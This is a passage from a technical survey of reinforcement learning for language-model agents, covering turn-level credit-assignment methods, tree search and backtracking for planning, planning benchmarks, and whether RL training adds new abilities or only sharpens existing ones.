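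### A critic over turns

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) trains one model for each of the nested questions. A critic learns from stored past runs to estimate the value of complete outputs. The policy then learns token by token within each turn, using the critic's estimate of that turn's advantage as its reward.

In Twenty Questions, the agent has to identify one of 157 words and loses a point for each question. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average score just above −17, and ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. However, PPO discards its old runs and ArCHer reuses them, so the hundredfold difference is not all due to better credit assignment. The policy was also small, a GPT-2 model with about 100 million parameters. A separate theoretical result supports working with turns. In the worst case, a token-level critic's error is larger than a turn-level critic's by a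 factor of $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. For 64 tokens and a discount factor of 0.95, that is 7.6.

*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps PPO's usual training on fresh rollouts but estimates values and advantages per turn. The critic makes one prediction per turn, just before the model starts writing, and every token in that turn's output gets the same advantage. Working per turn makes discounting usable. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward ten turns away keeps 90% of its weight, whereas a reward 1,000 tokens away keeps 0.004%. The $\lambda$ in generalised advantage estimation has the same problem, and Li and colleagues had to set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1 for token-level PPO.

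On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to target squares, a 7-billion-parameter model earned an average reward of 3.74 with Turn-PPO and 2.90 with token-level PPO, while training with GRPO crashed. The choice of method made little difference on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where a 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.75 with Turn-PPO, 0.73 with token-level PPO and 0.72 with GRPO.

### A critic that sees the answer

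A turn is hard to judge using only what the agent knows when relevant information is hidden from it. Asking a user about a special case may look unnecessary until the answer reveals a requirement. But during training, developers often have information the agent lacks. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave this information to the critic.

The programming task starts with a vague description of a Python function. The agent has up to ten rounds to ask questions and submit its code, which must pass ten hidden tests. Another language model plays the user and answers from a reference solution that the agent can't see. The critic has access to this solution and learns by comparing successful runs with less successful ones. It then scores individual turns to train the agent, and isn't needed after training.

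A critic with this information will sometimes reward a lucky guess. If a hidden requirement has two equally likely versions, a correct guess can score as well as asking. But guessing fails half the time and asking doesn't, so an accurate critic still scores asking higher on average. Success and win rates on the programming task and a companion web-design task were 6 percentage points higher than with other multi-turn methods. The simulated user could always consult a precise reference solution, which real users usually lack.

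### Runs that meet in the same state

Two agents, unlike two reasoning chains, can take different routes to the same state, such as a room or a web page. GiGPO, the method in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), uses these meetings for credit. *State2State* (2026) describes the calculation. The method finds environment states that recur across the runs on a task, compares the actions taken there, and adds the result to the usual advantage for the whole run:

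$$A(a) = A_{\text{run}} + \omega\, A_{\text{state}}(a).$$

Suppose three runs reach the same closed fridge. Two open it and later succeed, and the third walks away and fails. The average reward from this state is 2/3, so opening the fridge gets a state advantage of +1/3 and walking away gets −2/3, before any rescaling or discounting. This calculation needs no critic or extra rollouts, but it treats the three situations as equivalent even if one agent has already searched the bedroom and has information the others lack.

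Later comparisons by other teams are mixed. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GiGPO and with GRPO. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, GiGPO's success rate was 97.0% and GRPO's was 93.8%, but in WebShop GiGPO's was 40.9% and GRPO's was 45.7%. *From Verdict to Process* (2026) tested GiGPO on fact-checking, where states rarely recur. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO scored 43.2 on the main benchmark and GRPO scored 48.0. GiGPO probably suits environments with a small number of recognisable states, which few real tasks have.

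### Judging an action with hindsight

Hindsight methods start from the finished run and ask how much more likely an action looks once the outcome is known. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{\Pr(a \mid s, R=1)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

In the two-strategy example, the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for A and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for B.

The denominator on the left is easy to compute, but the numerator isn't. HCAPO, from *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), estimates the numerator by adding information about the outcome to the prompt and having the language model itself score the recorded action again. This avoids rerunning the environment but requires an extra pass. *GraphHCA* (2026) measured about 10 seconds for HCAPO's credit assignment on ALFWorld, the longest of the methods it compared. GraphHCA avoids the extra pass by estimating the right-hand side of the formula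 from success rates at each state.

The HCAPO paper acknowledges that small models may judge imprecisely and that prompts containing the outcome are unlike the model's normal input. The second problem may be serious, because He, Wu and Wang's experiment with opposite verdicts on the same solution gives reason to doubt that a model's reaction to being told the outcome shows which actions caused it.

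### ProVer: propose a segment, then test it

Jung and colleagues' own method, ProVer, also uses a language model to judge which part of a run mattered, but it uses that judgment only to decide where to run extra rollouts.

1. GRPO samples eight runs on a task. If one, two or three succeed, ProVer selects the successful run with the fewest turns.
2. A judge model reads that run in full and short previews of the failed ones. It can search the failed runs and open parts of them. It looks for a mistake that several of them share, then picks the shortest stretch of the successful run, at most four turns, that avoids or solves it.
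3. ProVer restores the environment and the history to just before the segment, and the current policy finishes the task eight times from there. It does the same from just after the segment.
4. The difference between the two success rates estimates the segment's advantage. If it is positive, ProVer adds it to the GRPO advantage of the model's tokens in the segment. Otherwise it changes nothing.

Suppose two of the eight original runs succeeded. ProVer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so each token in the chosen run starts with an advantage of 0.75. If two of the eight continuations that start before the segment succeed, and six of the eight that start after it do, the segment's tokens get an advantage of 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25.

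They trained two Qwen3.5 models on ALFWorld, WebShop and SearchQA, which involves answering questions by searching Wikipedia. The table gives average success rates as percentages. CriticSearch turns a language model's judgement of each action directly into credit.

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.07 | 60.12 |
| GRPO with as many rollouts as ProVer | 53.60 | 59.79 |
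| GiGPO | 55.53 | 59.90 |
| SPO-chain | 50.45 | 60.55 |
| CriticSearch | 54.26 | 62.28 |
| ProVer | 59.43 | 64.40 |

The gains over GRPO are 9.91% and 7.12% in relative terms, or 5.4 and 4.3 percentage points. The second row is the most useful comparison because it shows that giving GRPO more rollouts didn't help. Choosing the right segment also mattered. With random segments and the same testing procedure, the larger model averaged about 59.7%, slightly below GRPO. On SearchQA, 62.5% of the segments chosen by the judge passed the test, compared with 19.5% of random ones.

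On ALFWorld, the larger model generated 2.4% more tokens per training step than under GRPO, and each step took 10% longer. On SearchQA, it generated 16.8% more tokens per step, and each step took 62% longer. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, added 4 to 11 cents per step.

ProVer's gains may be smaller elsewhere for several reasons. Eight continuations give a coarse estimate of a segment's effect, and ProVer keeps only positive estimates. If a useless segment leaves the chance of success at 0.5, it still passes this filter about 40% of the time, and its average bonus is about 0.1 instead of zero. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Their derivation also assumes that repeating the segment's actions would produce the same responses. In a less predictable environment, the estimate would partly reflect chance variation in the one recorded response. ProVer also needs at least one success, so it can't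 help with tasks on which every run fails.

The reported error ranges come from evaluating each trained model three times, not from training it again. Replacing the judge with the full GPT-5.4 lowered the larger model's average to 62.4%. Jung and colleagues take this as evidence that an expensive judge is unnecessary. The drop could equally mean that repeated training runs differ by a couple of points, about half of ProVer's lead over GRPO.

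### Credit for finding useful evidence

Search agents allow a more specific measure of progress, because their documents can be judged separately from their reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, measure how likely the model would be to produce the reference answer from the question and the retrieved documents $D$ alone:

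$$\Phi(D) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\log\pi(y^*_\ell \mid x, D, y^*_{<\ell}),$$

where $y^*$ is the reference answer and $L$ its length in tokens. They leave out the agent's reasoning and queries because a policy could otherwise raise its score by mentioning likely answers.

The better of the two versions credits a search with the total change in $\Phi$ from just before the search to the end of the run. Suppose $\Phi$ starts at −8, rises to −4 after the first search, falls to −7 after a distracting second one and stays there after a third. The first search gets $-7-(-8) = +1$, and the second gets $-7-(-4) = -3$. The method, called ECA, rescales these numbers and compares them with those from other runs on the same question. It then removes any positive credit from searches that found nothing new and adds the result to the GRPO advantage with a small weight.

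This resembles potential-based reward shaping, but the final potential doesn't cancel. A run that finds good documents and then answers wrongly still gets credit for its searches, so the theorem that such shaping preserves the optimal policy doesn't apply. But the model can learn from groups in which every run fails. On the smaller of two models, ECA produced a non-zero signal in 97.8% of such groups.

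A non-zero signal isn't necessarily a useful one. When Wang and colleagues gave the credit only to the query and not to the reasoning before it, 98.0% of the failed groups still had a signal, but accuracy fell below GRPO's. Their main results are averages over seven question-answering benchmarks:

| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.19 | 37.82 |
| RLOO | 35.43 | 40.56 |
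| GiGPO | 36.96 | 41.09 |
| ECA | 38.22 | 42.62 |

ECA beats GRPO by 1.03 points on the smaller model and 4.80 on the larger one. RLOO, which differs from GRPO mainly in how it scales the advantages, scored 1.8 points below GRPO on the smaller model and 2.7 above it on the larger one. ECA's gain on the smaller model is therefore well below the differences between two nearly identical methods. On the larger model, ECA's 2.06-point lead over RLOO is a fairer measure of its gain.

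The change in behaviour is more convincing. GRPO training raised the share of the smaller model's runs that repeated a query from 24% to 42%, while with ECA the share was 25%. Wang and colleagues note that a document may supply a necessary intermediate fact without immediately making the final answer more likely, and ECA would then undervalue the search that found it.

### How far the tests reach

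Most of these methods train policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and ArCHer mostly trained far smaller ones. The tasks are also short. Jung and colleagues allowed 50 turns in ALFWorld, 30 in SearchQA and 15 in WebShop, and ECA's agents could search only three times. A software agent may need over 100 turns in an environment that is much slower to restore.

Some of the evidence against GRPO is also specific to one setup, which makes it weak evidence about GRPO in general. Li and colleagues found that GRPO training still crashed on multi-turn tasks after several changes to the algorithm, and concluded that GRPO has a basic weakness on such tasks. But Jung and colleagues used GRPO as a working baseline on WebShop, one of the same tasks, with different models and software.

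Zhang examined 42 papers on credit assignment in reasoning and agents. Only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget between the methods they compared. Ten repeated training to measure how much results vary, and 21 reported no uncertainty. Zhang found no systematic answer to whether a fixed amount of compute is better used for more rollouts or more precise credit, but conjectured that precise credit becomes worthwhile as runs get longer. ProVer's comparison with extra GRPO rollouts supports that conjecture, but only for small models and simulated tasks.

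Higher scores do not show that a method credited the right turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) observes that researchers still evaluate these methods mainly by whether the whole run succeeds.

### When the history no longer fits

A long run can exceed the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. One solution is for the model to summarise its history and continue from the summary. Writing the summary is also an action, and it has an unusually large effect because every later turn builds on the summary instead of the full history.

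If the history is $h$ and the model replaces it with a summary $m$, the summary's advantage is

$$A(h, m) = V(x, m) - V(h),$$

where $V(h)$ is the average chance of success over the summaries the policy might write. Suppose an agent repairing a program has discovered that one settings file must not change. If the summary mentions this, the agent succeeds 60% of the time, and if not, 30%. If the policy writes each kind of summary half the time, their advantages are +0.15 and −0.15.

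Training on the final reward can teach this in principle. The run is split into separate texts, each starting from the latest summary, and all of them get the same final reward. But detecting an advantage of 0.15 takes about 43 samples, and each long history normally occurs only once. Also, if training weights every text equally, a run with four summaries counts five times as much as a run with none, because it is split into five texts.

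Assigning credit more precisely would require writing several summaries of the same history, restoring the environment and continuing from each. Zhang lists a related method, Memory-R2, which groups new rollouts around matching memory states. The continuations have to be long for such a comparison to work. In Zhang's example, information that seems useless at turn 5 becomes critical at turn 25.

Summaries also cause problems for the other methods. GiGPO would treat two agents in the same environment state as equivalent even if only one had kept the warning about the settings file. A critic given only the new prefix lacks the information that the summary left out. Developers could give it the discarded history during training, much as SWEET-RL gives its critic the reference solution.

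## Planning: search outside the model and search within the chain

Planning means choosing an action by evaluating its later consequences. A policy can also choose well without planning if training has already made the right action the most probable. With a language model, planning can happen in three places. A search program can run the model many times and compare partial results. The model can write possible moves into its reasoning chain, follow them, and go back when they fail. Or the network can take later text into account in its internal computation before it writes the next token. A correct answer alone doesn't show which of these happened, or whether any did.

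### Tree search on a small puzzle

In the game Countdown, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic, using each once, to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10, in which the search considers three first moves. The last column of the table below adds invented ratings from a model misled by the 10 in the first row.

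| First move | Numbers left | Can they make 10? | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 = 10 | 3, 10 | No | 0.6 |
| 2 × 3 = 6 | 5, 6 | No | 0.2 |
| 2 + 3 = 5 | 5, 5 | Yes | 0.5 |

In Tree of Thoughts, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed in 2023, the language model suggests moves and rates the resulting states, and an ordinary program selects which states to pursue. One version keeps the best few states at each level. In this example, the search finds 5 + 5 = 10 if it keeps two states, but if it keeps only one, it follows the misleading 10 and fails.

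Monte Carlo tree search can recover from a bad rating because it revises its estimates as it goes. At each step it follows the move with the highest

$$\text{average rating} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of visits to that move and $N$ is the total for all the moves from the same state. The second term favours moves that the search has rarely tried. With $c = 1$ and one visit to each move, the scores are 1.65, 1.25 and 1.55, so the search continues from 2 × 5. It tries 3 + 10 = 13, which earns 0, and the average for 2 × 5 drops to 0.3. The scores are now 1.13, 1.38 and 1.68, so the search switches to 2 + 3 and can solve the puzzle.

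Both methods help small models. *PlanU* (2025) compared them on Blocksworld, where a plan must rearrange stacks of blocks. The planner can hold only one block at a time and can't lift a block with another on top of it (*Search, Fail, Recover*, 2026). With three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, a method based on Monte Carlo tree search beat Tree of Thoughts, which beat a plain reasoning chain.

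### Why DeepSeek's tree search failed

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-AI tried using tree search for both training and answering, following the example of the Go program AlphaGo. DeepSeek-AI prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, and used a pre-trained value model to guide a Monte Carlo tree search over those steps. It then trained both the policy and the value model on the resulting questions and answers, and repeated the cycle.

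Text offers far more possible continuations than a chess position does. DeepSeek-AI limited how far the search could extend each node, but the model could then get stuck with a mediocre solution. DeepSeek-AI also found it hard to train a value model that was accurate on individual steps. The value model guides every step of the search, so its errors affect everything the search produces. AlphaGo, by contrast, improved because its value model kept improving. DeepSeek-AI concluded that tree search with a value model trained beforehand can improve performance at inference time, but that repeated self-improvement through search remained a challenge. PPO's critics are also inaccurate on individual steps, which makes the value model a plausible explanation for this.

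Formal proof avoids some of these problems. A proof assistant such as Lean checks each step and returns the exact goals that remain, so the search can discard invalid steps immediately. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used reinforcement learning to train a network that guides a search over Lean proofs, and it solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean checked whether each step was valid, but the network still had to estimate which valid steps were promising.

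For ordinary text, *DeepSearch* (2025) builds Monte Carlo tree search into reinforcement learning and treats a segment of 256 tokens as one move. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, a path is at most 64 moves long, which keeps the tree to a manageable size, though the number of possible segments is still enormous. Segments of up to 1,024 tokens made the tree narrower and the search less likely to find a correct solution. Trees are also used to estimate values for credit assignment, as in SPO-tree, without any search when the model answers.

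### Writing the search as one text

A model can also run the search itself by writing every attempt into its chain. For the small puzzle, it would try 2 × 5, reject 13 and 7, return to the start, try 2 × 3, reject 11 and 1, return again, and finish with 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10. The model returns to an earlier state by writing it out again.

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 250 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 search transcripts for Countdown puzzles with four numbers. Twelve simple search programs produced the transcripts, only 57% of which reached the target. A second model of the same size learned from clean solutions to all 500,000 puzzles. On new puzzles, the model trained on searches solved 51% and the one trained on clean solutions solved 26%, although the search-trained model had seen far fewer correct answers. It also had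 to do the arithmetic and keep track of the remaining numbers itself, while these functions were built into the search programs.

Reinforcement learning can then treat the whole search as one rollout. Backtracking from a dead end has a positive advantage if it sometimes leads to a solution and giving up never does, so the model can learn to backtrack from a reward for the final answer, without any label for backtracking.

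Gandhi and colleagues tried two ways of improving their model with rewards. Repeated fine-tuning on its own correct searches raised accuracy by about 5 points, and an actor-critic method that rewarded correctness and took length into account raised it by about 6. The improved models solved about 36% of a sample of training puzzles that the search programs had failed to solve when they generated the data. A different program from the same set could have solved some of those puzzles. The models solved about 4% of a stricter sample, which contained only puzzles that none of the programs could solve.

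### Is backtracking worth its tokens?

Those results compare one long search with one short answer. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) gave a backtracking model and a model trained on clean solutions the same amount of computation at test time. The model trained on clean solutions could make many independent attempts, and counted as successful if any of them was right. It beat the backtracking model on Countdown but lost on hard Sudoku puzzles, which had only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. The models were tiny, at 17 and 38 million parameters, and both games have perfect verifiers, which favours independent attempts.

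Qin and colleagues give two reasons why the backtracking model did worse than the direct model on Countdown. The backtracking model copied the search order in its training data, including the inefficient parts, while the direct model found most of its solutions in fewer than ten attempts. The training texts also spelled out every step, including steps the model could have worked out without writing them down. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped, but not enough to overtake the direct model.

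Reinforcement learning with GRPO improved the backtracking model at every budget, and the model learned search strategies that were not in its training data. After the same training, the direct model was more accurate on a single attempt but gained less from repeated attempts. Learning to search by imitation may therefore be most useful as preparation for reinforcement learning.

### When rewards beat imitation

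Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, prove a more general result about imitation. In their setup, a model has a budget of $H$ tokens and receives no reward until it reaches a correct solution, then 1 for every token from that point to the end of the budget. With a budget of 10,000, a model that solves the problem after 4,000 tokens receives about 6,000, so reaching a correct solution sooner gives a higher reward.

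An imitation method learns from $n$ correct solutions by an expert and sees no rewards. A verifier-based method learns from $n$ of the base model's own attempts, each labelled with its reward. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfalls from the best expert are

$$\text{imitation: at least } \frac{H}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{verifier-based: at most } \frac{H}{n}.$$

If $n$ grows in proportion to $H$, the gap between the two shortfalls grows as $\sqrt{H}$ in tokens but shrinks as a share of the maximum reward. For $H = n = 10{,}000$, the shortfalls are 100 and 1, which are 1% and 0.01% of the maximum reward of about 10,000.

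The theorem assumes that the base model's solutions to a problem vary widely in how quickly they succeed, which makes them hard to imitate. It also assumes that the base model has a reasonable chance, on every problem, of producing a solution clearly better than its own average, which excludes problems it never solves. The expert must be statistically close to the base model. The lower bound for imitation applies to a worst case, not to every dataset.

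The condition that the expert be close to the model being trained matters in practice. DeepSeek-AI trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning and fine-tuned another on solutions from the much larger R1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the fine-tuned copy did significantly better on every benchmark. That doesn't contradict the theorem, because R1 was not close to the smaller model, but it limits how far the theorem applies to copying from a stronger teacher.

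Setlur and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only on a toy task, in which the model had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens. On the MATH benchmark they used a simpler verifier-based method, which sampled several answers and let a trained verifier choose one. This method used test-time tokens about eight times as efficiently as imitation. Imitation did better on problems where the base model's solutions varied little, as the theory would suggest. The experiments therefore provide more direct evidence for verification than for reinforcement learning.

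### What imitation and rewards teach about routes

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reduces planning to finding a path through a graph. In Blocksworld, each arrangement of blocks is a node and each legal move is an edge. The model receives a start node and a target node and writes the nodes in between. The analysis assumes that the model's choice of the next node depends only on the current node and the target.

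Under that assumption, supervised fine-tuning reproduces the frequencies in its data. If $N_{i,j,k}$ counts the examples with target $i$ in which the path went from node $j$ to node $k$, the trained model satisfies

$$\Pr(k \mid i, j) = \frac{N_{i,j,k}}{\sum_{k'} N_{i,j,k'}}.$$

If the training paths to E went from A to B three times and from A to C once, the model will choose B 75% of the time. If no training path to E went through A, the formula doesn't determine the model's choice at A, even if other examples showed that A leads to B and that B leads to E. Fine-tuning doesn't train the model to combine those two facts.

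When correct paths earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, policy gradient learns only from the correct paths the model generates, so its advantage comes from exploration, which turns up correct paths that were missing from the original data. In experiments with a one-layer transformer and a 100-node graph, policy gradient raised accuracy on new pairs of nodes, while more fine-tuning on the original data lowered it.

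The policy's paths also became less varied, even after it had reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. If two paths are equally good and the model uses each half the time, whichever it happens to sample earns a reward and becomes more likely to be sampled again, so chance eventually decides which one remains. By the end, the model wrote a single path for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs had fallen. A KL penalty preserved variety but somewhat reduced training accuracy.

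The result has limited bearing on current methods because this policy gradient has no baseline. GRPO makes no update when every rollout in a group succeeds, so the drift would stop at that point, but it could still occur earlier, while some rollouts fail.

Wang and colleagues also tested Q-learning, which trains the network to predict the action value of each possible move. With only a final reward, it failed almost completely. With a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for each illegal move, it kept all the valid routes and did better than policy gradient on new pairs. But penalizing illegal moves requires a program that can check every move, which is easy to write for Blocksworld but hard to write for an argument in prose.

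### Does routine skill come before strategy?

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* claims that training improves routine work, such as arithmetic and substitution, before it improves strategy. To separate the two, the paper collects phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, groups those with similar meanings, and keeps the 20% of groups that appear in the most solutions. Phrases in these groups, such as "let's try a different approach", count as planning, and everything else counts as execution.

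Early in training, the models quickly became more certain of their execution tokens, though this phase was short or absent in stronger models. Later, their planning phrases became more varied as accuracy and chain length increased. The early rise in certainty doesn't show that the models became more skilled at execution. When GPT-4o classified the errors in failed rollouts, strategic errors fell more than other errors in every model, and for Qwen2.5-7B-Base the other errors didn't fall at all. This fits the idea that strategy is the main source of improvement better than the idea that routine skill improves first.

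The paper's training method, HICRA, raises the advantage of every planning token by 20% of its absolute value. At a success rate of 0.5, a planning token gets an advantage of +0.6 in a correct rollout and −0.4 in a wrong one, instead of +0.5 and −0.5. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 31.0% with HICRA and 24.9% with GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores rose on four of six benchmarks and fell on two, including AIME 2024.

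These adjusted numbers average +0.1, so HICRA rewards a planning phrase even if it has no effect on the answer. Some of the increase in planning language under HICRA therefore comes from this built-in reward. The higher scores suggest that the extra planning language often helps Qwen models, but they don't show that HICRA has identified which plans were good.

### Planning that never reaches the page

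The clearest evidence of internal planning comes from experiments that Anthropic published in March 2025. Its researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second, they found internal activity corresponding to the words "rabbit" and "habit". The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit".

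They also changed that activity to test whether it affected what the model wrote. When they suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green". The intended ending therefore influenced the words before it, which is planning in the sense used here, though only over a single line of verse.

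Qin and colleagues tested a related ability through behaviour, by training a version of their Countdown model on searches with one intermediate step left out, so that it had to work out that step without writing it. This version did better than the model that wrote out the full search, and about as well as the direct model with repeated attempts. This suggests that a small network can look one step ahead internally, but neither experiment shows that a network can compare long plans without writing them out.

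### What planning benchmarks measure

PlanBench, a widely used set of planning problems, was once routinely used to show that language models can't plan. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu et al., 2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash solved 97% to 99% of the problems in four PlanBench domains without an external planner. GPT-5.4 solved only 7% to 49% alone, but 90% to 100% when it translated the problems into a formal language and a conventional planner solved them. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, averaged about 77% alone, compared with 28% for GPT-5.4. This gap suggests that GPT-5.4 was running with little or no reasoning, in which case its scores are weak evidence of its ability.

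PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) introduced a much harder test of 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. A program checked every plan, and the models had no tools. The researchers also replaced all the names with random strings, to see how much the models relied on familiar words. The table gives the number of problems solved. LAMA and Scorpion Maidu are conventional planners, which renaming doesn't affect.

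| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

The claim that language models can't plan is therefore out of date, and newer models probably score higher. Memorised solutions can't explain the results, because the problems were new. Familiarity with the domains may have helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight domains even when the names in them were random, but in the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than before the renaming.

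The language models had no tools, so they could not use an external search program to plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning tokens when the names were random, so it probably did much of the planning in its written chain. The language models required large clusters of GPUs, while the conventional planners ran on a single processor core and typically needed seconds. Conventional planners are also still clearly better at finding the shortest plan, not just a valid one.

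A model can sometimes produce a valid plan without looking ahead. In Blocksworld, Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This works for any arrangement, so the model has to follow a long procedure accurately but doesn't have to compare alternatives. Sokoban is a better test of foresight, because pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. On 45 Sokoban problems with ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

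## Whether training adds abilities or concentrates existing ones

Reinforcement learning may help a model solve more problems by teaching it new ways to reason, or by making it more likely to write solutions that the base model already wrote occasionally. Researchers call the second effect sharpening. A language model gives every token some probability, so the base model could in principle write any solution by chance, and training can't make one newly possible. Most of the evidence therefore uses pass@k with $k$ in the hundreds or thousands, to test whether the base model finds a correct solution within a practical number of attempts.

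### Base models overtake trained ones at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They tested Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six mathematics benchmarks, and other models on programming and visual mathematics. Both versions of each model got the same prompt and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt ($k = 1$), but the base models caught up at tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k = 128$.

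They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 hard competition problems. The table gives results in per cent on 821 similar problems that they held out of training, and on the easier MATH-500:

| Training steps | Held-out, pass@1 | Held-out, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
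| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and barely lowered pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on the held-out problems by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes through the training set, so much of the drop in pass@256 may come from repetition. In a comparison of six algorithms, however, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at pass@256 on MATH-500.

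The same pattern holds for individual problems. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 programming problems, a different base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. However, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every $k$. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning does not take a model beyond its base model's abilities, but that distillation can.

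Their other argument is weaker. They found that the base model gives the trained model's responses a high average probability per token, and infer that the base model could already reason that way. But they checked responses to only two problems, and a high average can hide a few very unlikely tokens. If the base model gave ten tokens in a 1,000-token chain a probability of 1% instead of near certainty, the chain's perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log probability per token) would rise by only about 5%, but the whole chain would be $10^{20}$ times less likely. Such tokens may well be decisive, since Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the gain from training by replacing under 5% of a base model's tokens.

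### Lucky answers and lucky samples

Pass@k gives credit for a correct answer even if the reasoning is wrong. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Critics of the Yue study therefore proposed a stricter metric, CoT-pass@k, which counts a rollout only if its reasoning is also correct. They found that training did extend the range of problems the models could solve in mathematics and programming.

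Yue and colleagues read chains of reasoning by hand to check whether the base model was only guessing correct answers. Of 25 school-level problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one correct chain. Among the hardest AIME problems, excluding those that were easy to guess, 5 of 6 did. Base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. Guessing probably inflates the base models' scores on hard problems with short answers, but it can't explain the whole result.

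The choice of benchmark can also hide new abilities. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out in *MATH-Beyond* that existing base models solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 within 1,024 attempts, which leaves a trained model almost nothing new to solve.

Conversely, chance can make an unchanged model seem to have learned to solve a problem. If the model's true success rate on the problem is 0.5%, it has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row. Another 128 attempts would then include at least one success 47% of the time. *Phantom Gains* (2026) guards against this error by running the same tests on a frozen model. Without a correction for multiple testing, the frozen model appeared to improve significantly in 13 of 660 tests.

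This makes it hard to interpret small changes in which problems count as solved. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but other problems became unsolvable, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found no narrowing in a 1-billion-parameter model, whose pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still call this sharpening, partly because the model's internal activity showed no improvement in recognizing reasoning mistakes after training.

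### Longer training and constructed tasks

NVIDIA's ProRL, published in May 2025, is the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues. NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the starting model failed no matter how many samples they drew, while the trained model succeeded every time. This result is hard to explain as sharpening in any practical sense. But it doesn't hold for every task, and in several of ProRL's plots the final model did worse at the largest $k$ than an earlier checkpoint.

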